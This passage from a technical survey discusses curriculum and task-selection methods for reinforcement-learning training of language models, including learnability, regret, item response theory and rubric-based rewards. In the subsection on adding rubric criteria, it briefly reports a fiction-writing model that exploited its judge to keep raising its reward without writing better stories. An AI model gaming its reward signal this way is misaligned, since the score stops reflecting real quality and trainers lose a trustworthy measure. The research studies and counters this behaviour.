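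With eight attempts at a task whose pass rate is p, the proposer's expected reward is (1−p) − (1−p)⁸, which peaks at p ≈ 0.26. The proposer is therefore rewarded for making harder tasks as the solver improves. Regret-based methods also train task generators, but with a different reward. The interpreter guarantees that the stored output is correct, but not that the program is worth understanding. A proposer could reach the best-rewarded pass rate with tedious arithmetic or obscure Python features.

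For open-ended instructions, which no interpreter can check, *LLM-as-a-Tutor* (2026) uses a language model as judge. In one variant, the judge reads an instruction and two of the policy's responses, and assesses each response for accuracy, completeness, depth and execution. It rewrites the instruction into a harder one only if it finds clear evidence that the responses leave no room for improvement.

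That caution makes sense because two good responses are weak evidence of mastery. If the policy gives an excellent response 70% of the time, both responses will be excellent in 49% of cases. The judge also has to recognize what a better response would look like, and a weak judge may label an instruction mastered only because it can't find the remaining flaws.

### Choosing which criteria to grade

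Trainers often score open-ended responses with a *rubric*, a list of criteria such as whether medical advice mentions the main side effects. A judge model marks which criteria a response meets, and the reward is the weighted share of points earned. Like tasks, criteria can stop distinguishing between responses. *Rubric Rewards from Item Response Theory* (Yazdani, Souri and colleagues, 2026) found that 52% to 80% of criteria got the same verdict for every response in a group, depending on the data and the policy.

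Their method, Rubric Response Theory (RRT), treats each response as a test taker and each criterion as an item. A response of quality z meets a criterion with probability

$$P = \Phi(a(z-b))$$

where a and b are the criterion's discrimination and difficulty, and Φ is the cumulative normal curve, which has nearly the same S-shape as the logistic curve. A network predicts a and b from the text of the prompt and the criterion, so it can handle rubrics it has never seen. It keeps learning from new verdicts as the policy changes. The reward for a response is the most probable value of z given all its verdicts and a normal prior.

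With u = a(z−b) and φ for the height of the normal bell curve at u, the information from one criterion is

$$I(z) = \frac{a^2\,\varphi(u)^2}{P(1-P)}$$

This is again the squared slope of the response curve divided by the variance of one verdict. For a = 1, the information is 0.64 for a criterion that responses of this quality meet half the time, and 0.07 for one they meet 99% of the time.

RRT uses this to save on judging, as an adaptive test saves on questions:

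1. Add up each remaining criterion's information over all the responses in the group, at their currently estimated qualities.
2. Have the judge assess every response on the criterion with the highest total.
3. Re-estimate the quality of each response from its verdicts so far.
4. Repeat until the judging budget runs out.

The assumptions of item response theory fit this use better than they fit choosing training tasks. The quality of a finished response stays constant throughout the test. The aim is also measurement, because the trainer needs to know which responses are better. But the criteria must all reflect one underlying quality, and a rubric that rewards both brevity and completeness breaks this assumption. Similar criteria also violated local independence more often than dissimilar ones.

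Yazdani and colleagues trained Qwen3.5-4B on four sets of rubrics, with GPT-5.5 as the judge. The table shows the average share of rubric points earned. All the RRT rows use a network that stays fixed during training.

| Reward | Criteria judged | Points earned |
|---|---|---|
| Weighted points (GRPO) | All | 73.8% |
| Weighted points (GRPO) | Random half | 71.4% |
| RRT | All | 75.2% |
| RRT | Random half | 73.2% |
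| RRT | Most informative half | 73.9% |

Choosing half the criteria by how informative they were, instead of at random, added only 0.7 points, and each result comes from a single training run. The reduction in training time is clearer. Judging was the slowest part of each training step, and halving it shortened the steps by 24% to 29% on the two datasets with timings.

Fewer criteria can be skipped if the rewards must closely match those from the full rubric. To keep a correlation of 0.95 with the full-rubric advantages, adaptive selection could skip 21% of the criteria and random selection 10%. Selection by discrimination alone could skip 13%, so difficulty matters too. When all criteria were judged and the network was updated during training, Qwen3.5-4B met 1.7 percentage points more criteria with RRT than with GRPO. For two other models, the difference was close to zero.

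### Adding criteria over time

RRT gets more out of an existing rubric, but it has nothing left to choose from once every response meets every criterion. A policy can also reach a high rubric score without producing good work. In *Rubric Curriculum RL* (Motwani, Krishnan and colleagues, 2026), a model trained to write fiction under a fixed rubric kept earning higher training rewards after its stories stopped improving, because it had learned to exploit the judge.

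Their method, RcRL, starts with one criterion and adds another every 100 steps. The newest criterion has half the total weight, and the older ones share the other half equally, so with five criteria each older one counts for 12.5%. The interval comes from a test in which each model trained on a single criterion for 200 steps. Scores on that criterion kept rising, but the overall quality of the models' stories peaked at about step 100 and then fell.

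RcRL also replaces absolute scores with comparisons. A frozen copy of the starting model compares every pair of responses in a group on each active criterion, and a response's reward for that criterion is the share of comparisons it wins. In a group of eight, each response takes part in seven comparisons. If the frozen model always picks a winner, the average number of wins is 3.5, which no single response can have, so the rewards on a criterion can never all be equal.

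This removes zero-variance groups for any single criterion, but it does not ensure that the differences reflect quality. If all eight stories are equally good on a criterion, the judge still has to rank them and may do so by length or style. GRPO would then reinforce those features, much as it would with a checker that accepts answers at random. The number of comparisons also grows with the square of the group size, from 28 per criterion for eight responses to 120 for 16.

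Motwani and colleagues tested the growing rubric and the pairwise comparisons separately on Qwen3-4B. FictionBench measures how often a judge prefers the trained model's stories to the starting model's. HealthBench scores answers to health questions, and its consensus subset uses criteria that several medical professionals have confirmed.

| Rubric and scoring | FictionBench win rate | HealthBench gain | Consensus subset gain |
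|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed, absolute | 57.5% | 8.3% | 7.5% |
| Fixed, pairwise | 69.6% | – | – |
| Growing, absolute | 55.7% | 13.4% | 23.9% |
| Growing, pairwise (RcRL) | 73.9% | 14.6% | 25.4% |

For fiction, pairwise comparison produced most of the gain, and the growing rubric helped only when combined with it. For health questions, the growing rubric produced most of the gain. Motwani and colleagues attribute this difference to the kind of criterion being judged. A judge can reliably tell whether an answer lists a treatment's side effects without comparing it to another answer, but comparing two plots is easier than scoring one.

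The order of the criteria seems to matter less than changing them, since three random orders also performed well. RcRL is therefore not an easy-to-hard curriculum, and it does not estimate how difficult its criteria are.

Each new criterion changes what the reward measures, so scores before and after the change are not comparable. Test publishers link such scores through anchor items, which are questions shared between versions of a test. Motwani and colleagues instead measured progress with fixed benchmarks and human readers. Three professional annotators each compared 500 pairs of stories and preferred the RcRL model's stories 70.5% of the time. Outside measures are especially important with pairwise rewards, because the average reward within a group is always one half, however good the responses are.

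## Curricula based on learning progress, regret and learnability

An automatic curriculum needs a score that ranks tasks and a rule that turns the scores into a training schedule. Reinforcement learning researchers first developed several such scores for game-playing agents and simulated robots, and language-model trainers have since adapted them. *Learning progress* measures how fast the policy is improving on a task, and *regret* measures how far it falls short of the best possible result. *Learnability* measures how inconsistent the policy's results are on a task, and it is the only one of the three that equals a quantity from adaptive testing.

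### Learning progress

Graves, Bellemare and colleagues (2017), in *Automated Curriculum Learning for Neural Networks*, scored tasks by how much a network learned from them. Their simplest score, *prediction gain*, is the fall in the network's loss on a batch after training on that batch. This overstates learning, because the network can fit the examples it has just seen without getting better at the task. *Self-prediction gain* therefore measures the loss on a second batch x′ from the same task:

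$$\nu = L(x', \theta) - L(x', \theta')$$

Here θ and θ′ are the network's weights before and after the update. A bandit algorithm called Exp3.S turns these gains into a curriculum:

1. Draw a task according to the current weights, with a small chance of picking any task at random.
2. Train on a batch from that task and compute the gain.
3. Divide the gain by the processing time, so that slow tasks have to teach more.
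4. Rescale the result to between −1 and 1, using the 20th and 80th percentiles of past gains as the limits.
5. Adjust the task's weight accordingly, and share a little weight among all tasks so that a neglected one can recover.

Graves and colleagues tested the method on supervised learning with LSTM networks, an older kind of sequence model. On three curricula, it sometimes halved the time needed to reach a satisfactory level. They also considered a score that takes less compute, the squared size of the gradient, but found that it favours tasks whose loss varies more. Another option was to measure progress only on the final target task, but those measurements are very noisy, and early in training no task may produce visible progress on a hard target.

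Two later methods applied learning progress to reinforcement learning. Teacher-Student Curriculum Learning (2017) also used a bandit, with improvement in task performance as its reward. ALP-GMM (absolute learning progress with Gaussian mixture models, 2019) handled tasks with continuous settings, such as the size of an obstacle. It uses the absolute value of learning progress, so a fall in performance raises a task's score as much as an equal rise does. This sends the learner back to tasks it is forgetting.

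Small changes in pass rate are hard to measure with 0/1 rewards. If a pass rate rises from 0.50 to 0.55, the standard error of the measured change is as large as the change even with 200 rollouts before it and 200 after.

### Regret

The regret of a policy on a task is the best achievable return minus the policy's own return. If a perfect agent would always reach the goal in a maze and the current agent reaches it 30% of the time, the regret is 0.7. An impossible maze has a regret of zero because even a perfect agent would fail. This is an advantage over searching for tasks the agent does badly on, which tends to produce impossible ones.

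PAIRED (2020) trained a generator to build levels with high regret while the agent learned to solve them. If the generator and agent reach equilibrium, the agent's policy minimizes its worst-case regret across levels. Computing regret requires the best achievable return, which is usually unknown, so PAIRED used a second agent's return instead.

Prioritized Level Replay (2021) creates levels at random instead of using a trained generator. It scores the levels and keeps the highest-scoring ones in a buffer, then draws training levels from the buffer according to their scores and the time since their last use. ACCEL (2022) also makes small random changes to high-scoring levels, so the buffer can gradually fill with harder ones.

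Both methods estimate regret with the agent's critic, the network that predicts future reward. One common estimate, MaxMC, averages the gap between the highest return obtained on the level and the critic's predictions during an episode. The other, positive value loss, averages how much the outcome exceeded those predictions, counting shortfalls as zero.

On a level with a final reward of 0 or 1, no discounting and a success rate of p, a perfect critic predicts p at the start of an episode. A success beats that prediction by 1−p and happens with probability p, so the first term of the positive value loss averages p(1−p), which is learnability. With this critic, MaxMC averages 1−p once the agent has solved the level at least once, which is the true regret if a perfect agent would always succeed.

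A poor critic can change the ranking. If the critic predicts 0.6 throughout a level that the agent always solves, both estimates are 0.4. Positive value loss would then rank this mastered level above every level where the critic is accurate, since those levels score p(1−p), which is at most 0.25.

Rutherford, Beukman and colleagues (2024), in *No Regrets*, found this kind of failure in practice. They tested an agent trained to steer a simulated robot using only distance readings, on 2,500 levels spread evenly over success rates from 0 to 1. MaxMC showed no correlation with learnability and a slight positive correlation with the success rate. On solvable levels, true regret falls as the success rate rises, so the correlation with success rate had the wrong sign. Positive value loss correlated weakly with learnability but was so noisy that solved levels often scored high. Rutherford and colleagues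 suspect that the critic was inaccurate because the robot could see so little of its surroundings.

When training was restricted to solvable levels, using regret (1−p) as the score worked about as well as the paper's own learnability method. Without that restriction, the same score performed poorly because it favoured impossible levels. To use this score, a developer would therefore have to know which levels are solvable, which is rarely possible outside a simulator.

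### Intermediate success

Goal GAN (2018) trained a network to generate goals of intermediate difficulty, which the agent reached sometimes but not always. Learnability applies the same idea by scoring each task as p(1−p), where p is the agent's success rate. Rutherford and colleagues interpret p as the chance of a useful success and 1−p as the room for improvement. Earlier work on ProCuRL had shown that choosing the task with the highest p(1−p) gives the largest expected improvement at each step in two simple learning settings.

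Their method, Sampling for Learnability, needs no critic:

1. Generate 5,000 random levels and run the current policy on each.
2. Keep the 1,000 levels with the highest p(1−p).
3. Make 50 updates, drawing half of each batch from these levels and half from new random ones.
4. Discard the buffer and start again.

To test the agents, the team sampled 10,000 solvable levels, found those on which each agent did worst, and reran the agents on them so that bad luck in the first round would not count. In the robot task, all methods had similar average success, but the learnability method did better on the worst levels. In Minigrid, a standard set of grid mazes, it matched most methods on hand-designed levels and beat them on the worst sampled ones.

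The extra attempts took little time because the simulators ran thousands of levels in parallel on one chip, an advantage language models don't have. The method also assumes that each level has deterministic dynamics and ends in either success or failure.

### Learnability in language models

*LILO* (Foster, Sims et al., 2025) applies learnability to language models. At each step, it draws four times as many questions as it needs, makes eight attempts at each and trains on the quarter with the highest estimated p(1−p). Foster and colleagues found that refreshing a buffer only occasionally, as Sampling for Learnability does, caused severe overfitting, so LILO selects a new set of questions at every step.

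They also prove that the improvement from one small update is at most proportional to p(1−p). Like similar bounds, this one does not guarantee any improvement. It also does not apply to standard GRPO, because dividing by the standard deviation removes the factor p(1−p).

| Algorithm and training data | Test accuracy without LILO | With LILO | Reduction in steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPO, MATH | 19.1% | 21.8% | 2.5 times |
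| VinePPO, GSM8K | 53.2% | 55.9% | 3.3 times |
| GRPO, ORZ57K | 35.5% | 37.1% | 1.5 times |

The last column compares how many steps training with and without LILO needed to reach the best accuracy achieved without it. The savings in compute depend on how much of each step goes to generation. With LILO, a PPO step took 280 seconds instead of 220, but training reached the previous best score on MATH in about half the time. In the GRPO runs, LILO used four times as many rollouts per step and needed about two-thirds as many steps, so it used about 2.7 times as many rollouts to reach the same score. VinePPO already makes hundreds of attempts per question to estimate its advantages, so LILO's eight extra attempts add little compute.

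Training on questions with high learnability did not always help a model learn. When Foster and colleagues continued training a model that had already been through heavy reinforcement learning, LILO still found plenty of questions with mixed results, but the model barely improved. They suggest the model may have lacked capacity, started to overfit or forgotten old questions while learning new ones.

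### Regret without a critic

Faro, Bogunovic and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier Learning*, estimate regret from the rollouts that GRPO already produces. For a problem with s successes in n attempts, the score is

$$\rho = \mathbf{1}[s \ge 1] - \frac{s}{n}$$

The first term is 1 if the policy solved the problem at least once and 0 otherwise. One success in eight attempts gives a score of 0.875, seven give 0.125, and none or eight give zero. This is MaxMC with the observed pass rate in place of the critic's prediction. Its expected value, (1−p) − (1−p)ⁿ, equals that of Absolute Zero's reward for proposing tasks, and for eight attempts it also peaks near p = 0.26. The score therefore favors hard tasks, whereas p(1−p) is the same for one success and seven.

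A puzzle generator supplies the problems, and each combination of its settings is a level. A level's priority is its average ρ over recent problems plus a bonus that grows with the time since its last use. Like ACCEL, Frontier Learning also mutates levels. It changes one setting at random, mostly in levels with success rates between 5% and 95%. The method doesn't require knowing in advance which settings make a puzzle harder.

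After 500 steps of training on exact dice probabilities, Qwen3-4B-Base scored 71.8% with Frontier Learning. With regret-based replay on a fixed set of levels, it scored 31.2%, no better than the 31.9% from uniform sampling. Selecting levels by regret helped little until mutation added new levels to select from.

### A moving target difficulty

AdaRFT, a method by Shi, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Efficient Reinforcement Finetuning via Adaptive Curriculum Learning*, uses fixed task difficulties and a moving target. Another model, Qwen2.5-Math-7B, first attempts every problem 128 times, and the problem's difficulty d is the percentage of attempts that fail. At each step, AdaRFT trains on the 1,024 problems whose difficulty is closest to the target T. It then moves the target according to the average reward R:

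$$T_{\text{new}} = T + 50\tanh(2(R - 0.5))$$

The target stays between 0 and 100. It starts at 0, so the first batch contains the easiest problems. If the model solves 90% of them, the target rises to 33. If the model then solves only 30% of the next batch, the target falls to 14.

This resembles a crude adaptive test that gives a thousand items at a time. The target difficulty rises after good results and falls after bad ones, so it tends towards the level at which half the attempts succeed, which on the Rasch scale equals the test taker's ability. But the difficulties were all calibrated on a single model, and the model in training may find different problems hard.

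On data spread evenly over difficulty levels, a 1.5-billion-parameter model scored 41.1% with AdaRFT, compared with 37.2% for uniform PPO and 37.3% for a schedule that raised difficulty at a fixed rate. Adapting difficulty to the rewards seems to matter more than just going from easy to hard. Across two models and three datasets, AdaRFT's gain over PPO ranged from 0.7 to 3.9 points.

Scoring 10,000 problems takes 1.28 million attempts, while about 100 training steps include only some 100,000 problem visits. Using such difficulty scores makes sense only if they already exist or several training runs can share them. Ratings by GPT-4o would be much cheaper, but their correlation with the model's success rates was only −0.32. Shi and colleagues consider these ratings a practical substitute, although they leave most of the variation in difficulty unexplained.

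### Bandits over categories and problems

If the training data fall into natural categories, a selector can choose a category instead of a single task. Each category gets many more rollouts than any one problem, so its score is less noisy. SEC, the method of Chen and colleagues, uses the average absolute GRPO advantage r of a category's problems. After each step it updates the category's value Q by

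$$Q_{\text{new}} = \alpha r + (1-\alpha)Q$$

where α is the weight on new results. SEC then draws categories with probabilities proportional to e^(Q/τ), where the temperature τ controls how strongly it favours the best ones.

With Qwen2.5-3B, SEC raised accuracy on Countdown arithmetic puzzles harder than those in training from 47.9% to 54.2%. With Qwen2.5-7B, random sampling did slightly better on these puzzles, at 56.6% against 55.5% for SEC. Chen and colleagues suggest that a stronger model needs less guidance because it can already attempt hard problems.

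SEC computes the advantages for each problem before averaging, so a category split between mastered and impossible problems gets a low score even if its average pass rate is 0.5. But partial credit can inflate the score. In the puzzle experiments, a wrong answer in the right format earned 0.1 and any other wrong answer earned 0. If half of a group gets 0.1 and the other half 0, GRPO's division by the standard deviation produces advantages of +1 and −1. The group then adds as much to its category's score as a group with half its answers correct, although the policy has not solved anything.

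DUMP, from Wang, Cui and colleagues (2025), in *DUMP*, uses the same average absolute advantage but adds a bonus for rarely sampled categories:

$$\text{score}_j = \hat L_j + \sqrt{\frac{2\log(N+1)}{n_j+1}}$$

Here L̂ is the average over the category's last 300 rollouts, n is the number of samples drawn from category j, and N is the total over all categories. On 15 sets of logic problems, DUMP raised the average test reward from 0.90 to 1.17, on a scale from −2 to 2. The reward fell on four sets, including LogiQA, where it went from 1.94 to 1.70. Always picking the category with the highest score did worse than sampling categories with probability proportional to e^(score/τ), because always picking the highest led the selector to settle on one category early and fail to adapt.

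The ACTOR-CURATOR method of Gu and colleagues needs no categories. A second language model with 0.6 billion parameters, the curator, reads randomly drawn candidate problems and assigns each a selection probability. After every update, the method estimates how much the policy improved on each selected problem and, in its idealized form, changes the probabilities by

$$q_{\text{new}}(x) \propto q(x)\,e^{\eta \hat U(x)}$$

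where η is a step size and Û is the estimated improvement divided by the chance of selecting the problem. If a problem has a 1 in 50 chance of selection, its improvement counts 50 times when its turn comes. This keeps the average credit fair but makes single estimates noisy.

Over 100 training steps, Qwen2.5-3B peaked at 62.1% on Countdown with ACTOR-CURATOR, compared with 58.9% with SEC and 44.7% with uniform sampling. On MATH500, uniform sampling scored higher than ACTOR-CURATOR, at 83.0% compared with 81.0%. The curator added about 9% to training time.

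### What adaptive testing adds, and what it lacks

Learnability equals Rasch item information, so Sampling for Learnability, LILO and an adaptive test based on the Rasch model would rank any set of tasks identically given the same pass-rate estimates. Item response theory therefore helps only through parts other than its item-information ranking.

The shared scale is the most useful of these. LILO attempts every candidate question eight times, and a selector with a shared scale could avoid those attempts. Discrimination can identify tasks whose results don't depend on ability. Explicit uncertainty shows which estimates need more data. DUMP's bonus is a rough substitute for that uncertainty, but it depends on how often the selector has sampled a category, not on how much the policy has changed since.

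Unlike item information, learning progress measures change directly. It also doesn't require all tasks to reflect one ability. If the policy is improving in geometry but not in algebra, separate progress scores show the difference, while a single ability estimate would average the two. However, measuring a change in performance takes more data than measuring its current level.

| Method | What it estimates | Extra cost | What breaks it |
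|---|---|---|---|
| Self-prediction gain | Fall in loss on fresh examples | Two more passes over a new batch | Noise in small changes |
| Teacher-Student, ALP-GMM | Recent change in performance | Repeated results on similar tasks | Noise, slow progress |
| Prioritized Level Replay, ACCEL | Regret, using a critic | Almost none with PPO | An inaccurate critic |
| Sampling for Learnability, LILO | p(1−p) | Attempts at every candidate | Random rewards |
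| Frontier Learning | Failure rate on problems solved at least once | Almost none, but needs a generator | Random rewards |
| AdaRFT | Difficulty with 50% success | Up to 128 attempts per problem, once | Difficulties that don't fit the policy |
| SEC, DUMP | Average absolute advantage of a category | Almost none | Random rewards, poorly chosen categories |
| ACTOR-CURATOR | Improvement from one update | About 9% more time | Scoring with the training responses |

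### Four tasks that separate the scores

Four invented tasks illustrate the differences. The first has a broken checker that accepts half of all answers at random. On the second, the policy has a steady pass rate of 0.99. On the third, the pass rate has recently risen from 0.01 to 0.02. On the fourth, it has fallen from 0.99 to 0.90 because the policy is forgetting. The table assumes that every estimate is exact and up to date, that the last three tasks have a discrimination of 1, and that a perfect policy would always solve them.

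| Score | Coin flip | Mastered | Improving | Being forgotten |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Learnability, Rasch information | 0.25 | 0.01 | 0.02 | 0.09 |
| Information with known discrimination | 0 | 0.01 | 0.02 | 0.09 |
| Absolute advantage, large groups | 1.00 | 0.20 | 0.28 | 0.60 |
| True regret | 0 | 0.01 | 0.98 | 0.10 |
| MaxMC with a perfect critic | 0.50 | 0.01 | 0.98 | 0.10 |
| Frontier Learning, 8 attempts | 0.50 | 0.01 | 0.13 | 0.10 |
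| Learning progress | 0 | 0 | 0.01 | −0.09 |
| Absolute learning progress | 0 | 0 | 0.01 | 0.09 |

Learnability and Rasch information both rank the coin flip first. Foster and colleagues acknowledge this limitation of learnability and give the same example. True regret is zero because no policy could do better than 0.5, but practical estimates of regret are calculated as if one lucky success proved that the policy could always succeed. AdaRFT would give the task a difficulty of 50 and select it whenever the target difficulty was close to 50.

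A well-estimated discrimination parameter would filter out the coin-flip task, but estimating it requires evidence that the task's pass rate stays the same as ability changes. That evidence could come from many other models' results before training, or from a long record of the policy's own results. FADE's loadings could not reveal a broken checker because they are based on text.

Measured learning progress is also zero for the coin flip, but only with enough data. Its pass rate changes by an average of 0.20 between two groups of eight rollouts by chance. A selector that takes the absolute value of each change would therefore rank the coin flip above the task that the policy is forgetting. Averaging the changes over many visits before taking the absolute value avoids this. Even then, a worthwhile task on which the policy is temporarily stuck would score zero, just like the coin flip.

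ACTOR-CURATOR can also show false progress on a coin flip, but for a different reason. It scores the updated policy on the same responses that trained it. Suppose two of four responses earn a reward by luck, so their advantages are 0.5 and those of the others are −0.5. If the update makes the lucky responses 1.1 times as probable and the others 0.9 times, the estimated improvement is 0.05, although the pass rate can't change. Gu and colleagues prove that their estimate is unbiased, but the proof assumes that the updated policy is independent of the responses used to score it. Prediction gain has the same flaw, which Graves and colleagues corrected by measuring on fresh examples. For a language model, this would require extra rollouts.

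All the scores rank the mastered task last or close to it, but they differ on the task whose success rate rose from 0.01 to 0.02. Regret ranks it first because nearly all of its possible improvement remains. Learnability ranks it just above the mastered task because a group of eight attempts at p = 0.02 has an 85% chance of containing no success. Its learning progress score is low because the rise is only 0.01, and reducing the standard error to that size takes about 300 rollouts before the change and 300 after. In log-odds, the same rise is 0.70, more than three times the change from 0.50 to 0.55, so the choice of scale matters as much for learning progress as it does for information.

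Signed learning progress ranks the forgotten task last, which would make the forgetting worse. Absolute learning progress ranks it first among the tasks with real rewards, and the drop of 0.09 equals its standard error after only about a dozen rollouts on each side. Learnability also rises ninefold, from 0.01 to 0.09, but only if the selector has new results for the task. A selector using the old estimate of 0.99 would rarely try the task again. In DUMP, a mastered category with an average advantage of zero is about 3,000 times less likely to be drawn than a category with an average advantage of 0.8 and the same bonus.

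A shared ability scale can make this worse. If the policy improves on most tasks, a model with a single ability estimate predicts that it has improved on the forgotten task too. ARCUS likewise moves its estimates for unvisited tasks towards the easy end. The time bonuses in Prioritized Level Replay and Frontier Learning eventually cause such tasks to be sampled again. LILO avoids outdated estimates by testing the current model on random questions at every step, which is also why it needs so many rollouts.

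## When the most informative task is not the best training task

Item information and the scores used in training often agree, because measuring and teaching both need tasks with uncertain outcomes. But a task can reveal a lot about a model's ability and still teach the model little or even make it worse.

### How education separates practice from testing

Math Garden, a Dutch website where children practise arithmetic, uses the Rasch model but doesn't select questions as a test would. After each answer, it updates the child's estimated ability by

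$$\theta_{\text{new}} = \theta + K(S - E)$$

where S is the child's score on the question, E is the score the model predicted and K sets the size of the step. The question's difficulty moves in the opposite direction. The rule comes from the Elo ratings used in chess. It needs no calibration beforehand, and it follows children as they learn.

The practice website described in *Computer adaptive practice of Maths ability using a new item response model* (2011) picked questions that a child had, on average, a 75% chance of answering correctly. Vermeiren, Kruis and colleagues (2025) explain in *Psychometrics of an Elo-based large-scale online learning system* that a test measures ability best at a 50% success rate, but that this rate is too low to keep learners motivated. Children can now choose between success rates of 90%, 75% and 60%. At 90%, reaching the same precision takes almost three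 times as many answers as at 50%. The website partly makes up for this by also using response times.

A language model doesn't need easier tasks to stay motivated. The 75% target is also not based on strong evidence about learning. *How to continue?*, a study of Math Garden, describes the effects of adaptive mathematics programs as mostly disappointing so far.

Another reason to separate teaching from testing does apply to language models. Jonsdottir and Stefansson (2018), in *From evaluation to learning*, point out that the models used in testing assume that a student's ability is fixed. On their website for university mathematics and statistics, the average grade of 162 students rose as the students answered more questions. They concluded that teaching needs its own rules for choosing questions. Their planned rules start with easy questions, raise the difficulty as the grade improves, repeat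 questions the student got wrong, and bring back some old material to refresh the student's memory.

Girard, Minn and colleagues (2026), in *Counterfactual Learning of New Adaptive Instructional Policies using Logged Data*, instead reward a teaching policy for assigning hard exercises that students solve. A solved exercise of difficulty d earns d − d₀, where d₀ is the difficulty of the easiest exercise, and a failure earns nothing. Under the Rasch model, the expected reward is (d − d₀)p. Setting its derivative to zero gives the best success rate:

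$$p = 1 - \frac{1}{d - d_0}$$

This target depends on the exercise bank as well as the student. For a student with an ability of 0, it is 47% in one of the study's datasets, where the easiest exercise has a difficulty of −1.76, and 73% in another, where the easiest is at −4.75. Adding one very easy exercise to a bank would raise the target for everyone. Girard and colleagues estimated from old records that their policies would earn up to 39% more reward than the existing ones, but did not use them to teach anyone. They describe the reward as a proxy for well-chosen challenge, not a measure of learning.

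### The eighty-five percent rule

Wilson, Shenhav and colleagues (2019), in *The Eighty Five Percent Rule for optimal learning*, derived a target success rate from a model of learning itself. Their learner sorts examples into two classes, such as dots moving left and dots moving right. It perceives each example's distance from the class boundary, Δ, with normally distributed noise. If β is the learner's precision, meaning one divided by the standard deviation of the noise, then

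$$\text{error rate} = F(-\beta\Delta)$$

where F is the cumulative normal curve. The learner follows the gradient of the error rate, and learning changes only β. The size of the gradient with respect to β is

$$\Delta\,\varphi(\beta\Delta)$$

where φ is the height of the normal bell curve. This is zero for an example on the boundary, because no amount of precision helps there, and small for a very clear example. It peaks at βΔ = 1, where the error rate is F(−1), or 15.9%. The best accuracy is therefore about 84%, which Wilson and colleagues round to 85%. As the learner improves, the best examples become harder but the best accuracy stays the same. It does depend on the shape of the noise, and falls to 82% for Laplace noise and 75% for Cauchy noise, which has very heavy tails.

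In simulations, a one-layer network, a two-layer network that classified handwritten digits and a model of perceptual learning in monkeys all learned best when training accuracy was at or near 85%. For the digits, test accuracy differed by about 10% between the best and worst training accuracies.

The rule depends heavily on there being two classes. A learner that knows nothing can reach 50% accuracy by guessing between two classes, whereas a language model that finds the right number for an open-ended problem half the time knows a great deal. Guessing also shifts the peak of item information, which falls at a success rate of 0.81 when there are two answer options. Errors are more useful with two classes too, because a wrong answer reveals the right one, while a wrong answer to a mathematics problem leaves almost every other number possible.

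GRPO also learns differently from these simulated learners, which trained on one example at a time. It needs rewards to differ within a group, and at a pass rate of 0.84 about a quarter of groups of eight contain only successes. Wilson and colleagues leave open what happens with batches or more than two classes, but they suggest that a fast learner may do best with some harder examples in each batch.

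### Moving past medium difficulty on GSM8K

Li, Chen and Lu (2026), in *A Step Harder, Not a Step Too Far*, tested whether GRPO works best when the training problems stay at medium difficulty. They trained Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct on GSM8K, a set of 7,473 school mathematics problems, and measured its single-attempt accuracy. A developer who cares about pass@k would already have a reason to prefer harder tasks.

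They first followed 1,495 of the problems through an ordinary GRPO run, with 32 attempts at each problem at each of 14 checkpoints. The average success rate rose from 0.66 to 0.80. The order of difficulty remained fairly stable, with a rank correlation of 0.81 between the start and the end. But of the 270 problems that began with success rates between 0.375 and 0.625, only 56 were still in that band at the end. Another 104 had moved into it.

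Some of this turnover is sampling noise. If true pass rates were spread evenly, about a third of the problems in the band would leave it on a second measurement even with no change in the model. After 100 steps, 41% had left, so much of the early turnover may be noise, but noise alone cannot explain the 79% that had left by the end. Li and colleagues also report that the pass rates of 53% of problems reversed direction at least once, ignoring changes smaller than 0.125. For a problem with a pass rate of 0.5, that threshold is one standard error of the measured change. With a threshold of 0.25, only 5% reversed.

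The main experiment compared two curricula. In both, the model attempts each problem eight times and trains on it only if the number of successes falls within the current band. The fixed-medium curriculum keeps the band at three to five successes. The staged curriculum starts at five to seven and lowers both limits by one at each stage, ending at one to three. A stage ends when accuracy on a separate set of 128 problems has not improved for 100 updates, and the next stage starts from the best checkpoint. The table gives test accuracy, which was 0.614 before training.

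| Training | Seed 1 | Seed 2 | Seed 3 | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary GRPO | 0.646 | 0.641 | 0.646 | 0.644 |
| Fixed medium band | 0.646 | 0.642 | 0.647 | 0.645 |
| Easy to hard, ranked once before training | 0.654 | 0.650 | 0.654 | 0.652 |
| Staged, after the band of 2 to 4 successes | 0.656 | 0.654 | 0.668 | 0.659 |
| Staged, after 100 updates at 1 to 3 successes | 0.635 | 0.640 | 0.646 | 0.641 |

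Training only on medium-difficulty problems was no better than training on all of them. Moving one difficulty band higher gave the best result, and moving two bands higher eliminated the gain. The ranking made before training did well even though it became outdated. At step 5,500, the next 500 problems had an average success rate of 0.56, whereas the original ranking implied 0.40.

Three seeds on one dataset are weak evidence for a general rule. The staged curriculum beat the fixed band by 1.0, 1.1 and 2.1 points, which gives a 95% confidence interval of −0.1 to 2.9 points for the mean difference. The average gap is about 19 of GSM8K's 1,319 test problems, and in one fixed-medium run accuracy fell by 2.8 points between consecutive evaluations. However, the scoring put the staged curriculum at a disadvantage, because its checkpoint was chosen without the test set, while the first three rows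 show the best test accuracy at any point in each run.

Two of the three runs had already begun to deteriorate before they reached the hardest band, which further weakens the claim that this band is harmful. In the first run, accuracy on the separate problems for the previous band peaked at 0.644 and fell to 0.552 within another 100 updates. In the third, it fell from 0.681 to 0.557. These drops are larger than any that followed the move to the hardest band. Training for longer could therefore have caused some of the decline that Li and colleagues attribute to difficulty. They acknowledge that they used one model family and one dataset, and that the staged runs had a smaller pool of problems.

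### Improvement on other tasks

A pass rate describes one task, but developers want the model to improve on tasks it has never seen. In *What Will Post-Training Fix?*, Duan (2026) studied which unseen problems models get better at solving after training, comparing 18 trained versions of two 1.5-billion-parameter models on up to 1,532 competition problems. Most of these versions came from different groups, which used different data and algorithms. The main analysis covers problems that the starting model solved at least once but in no more than about 10% of attempts.

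Duan first measured how predictable the gains were by splitting the trained versions into two halves and correlating their average gains. The Spearman–Brown formula, which predicts how a test's reliability changes with its length, then put the highest correlation any predictor could reach at about 0.9. Average gains were therefore highly reproducible across independent runs, although only about a third of the variation in a single run was shared with other runs. The pattern was specific to the starting model rather than to the problems themselves, as gains for the two starting models correlated at only 0.25.

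The starting pass rate predicted these gains poorly, with rank correlations of 0.19 and 0.29. The narrow range of pass rates could explain part of this. But among problems with starting pass rates between 0.1 and 0.5, the correlation for one of the models was only 0.11. Learnability rises throughout that range, so the correlation should have been clearly positive if learnability predicted where a model improves. A problem's similarity to public training sets was also unrelated to its gain, so the improvements weren't limited to near-copies of training problems.

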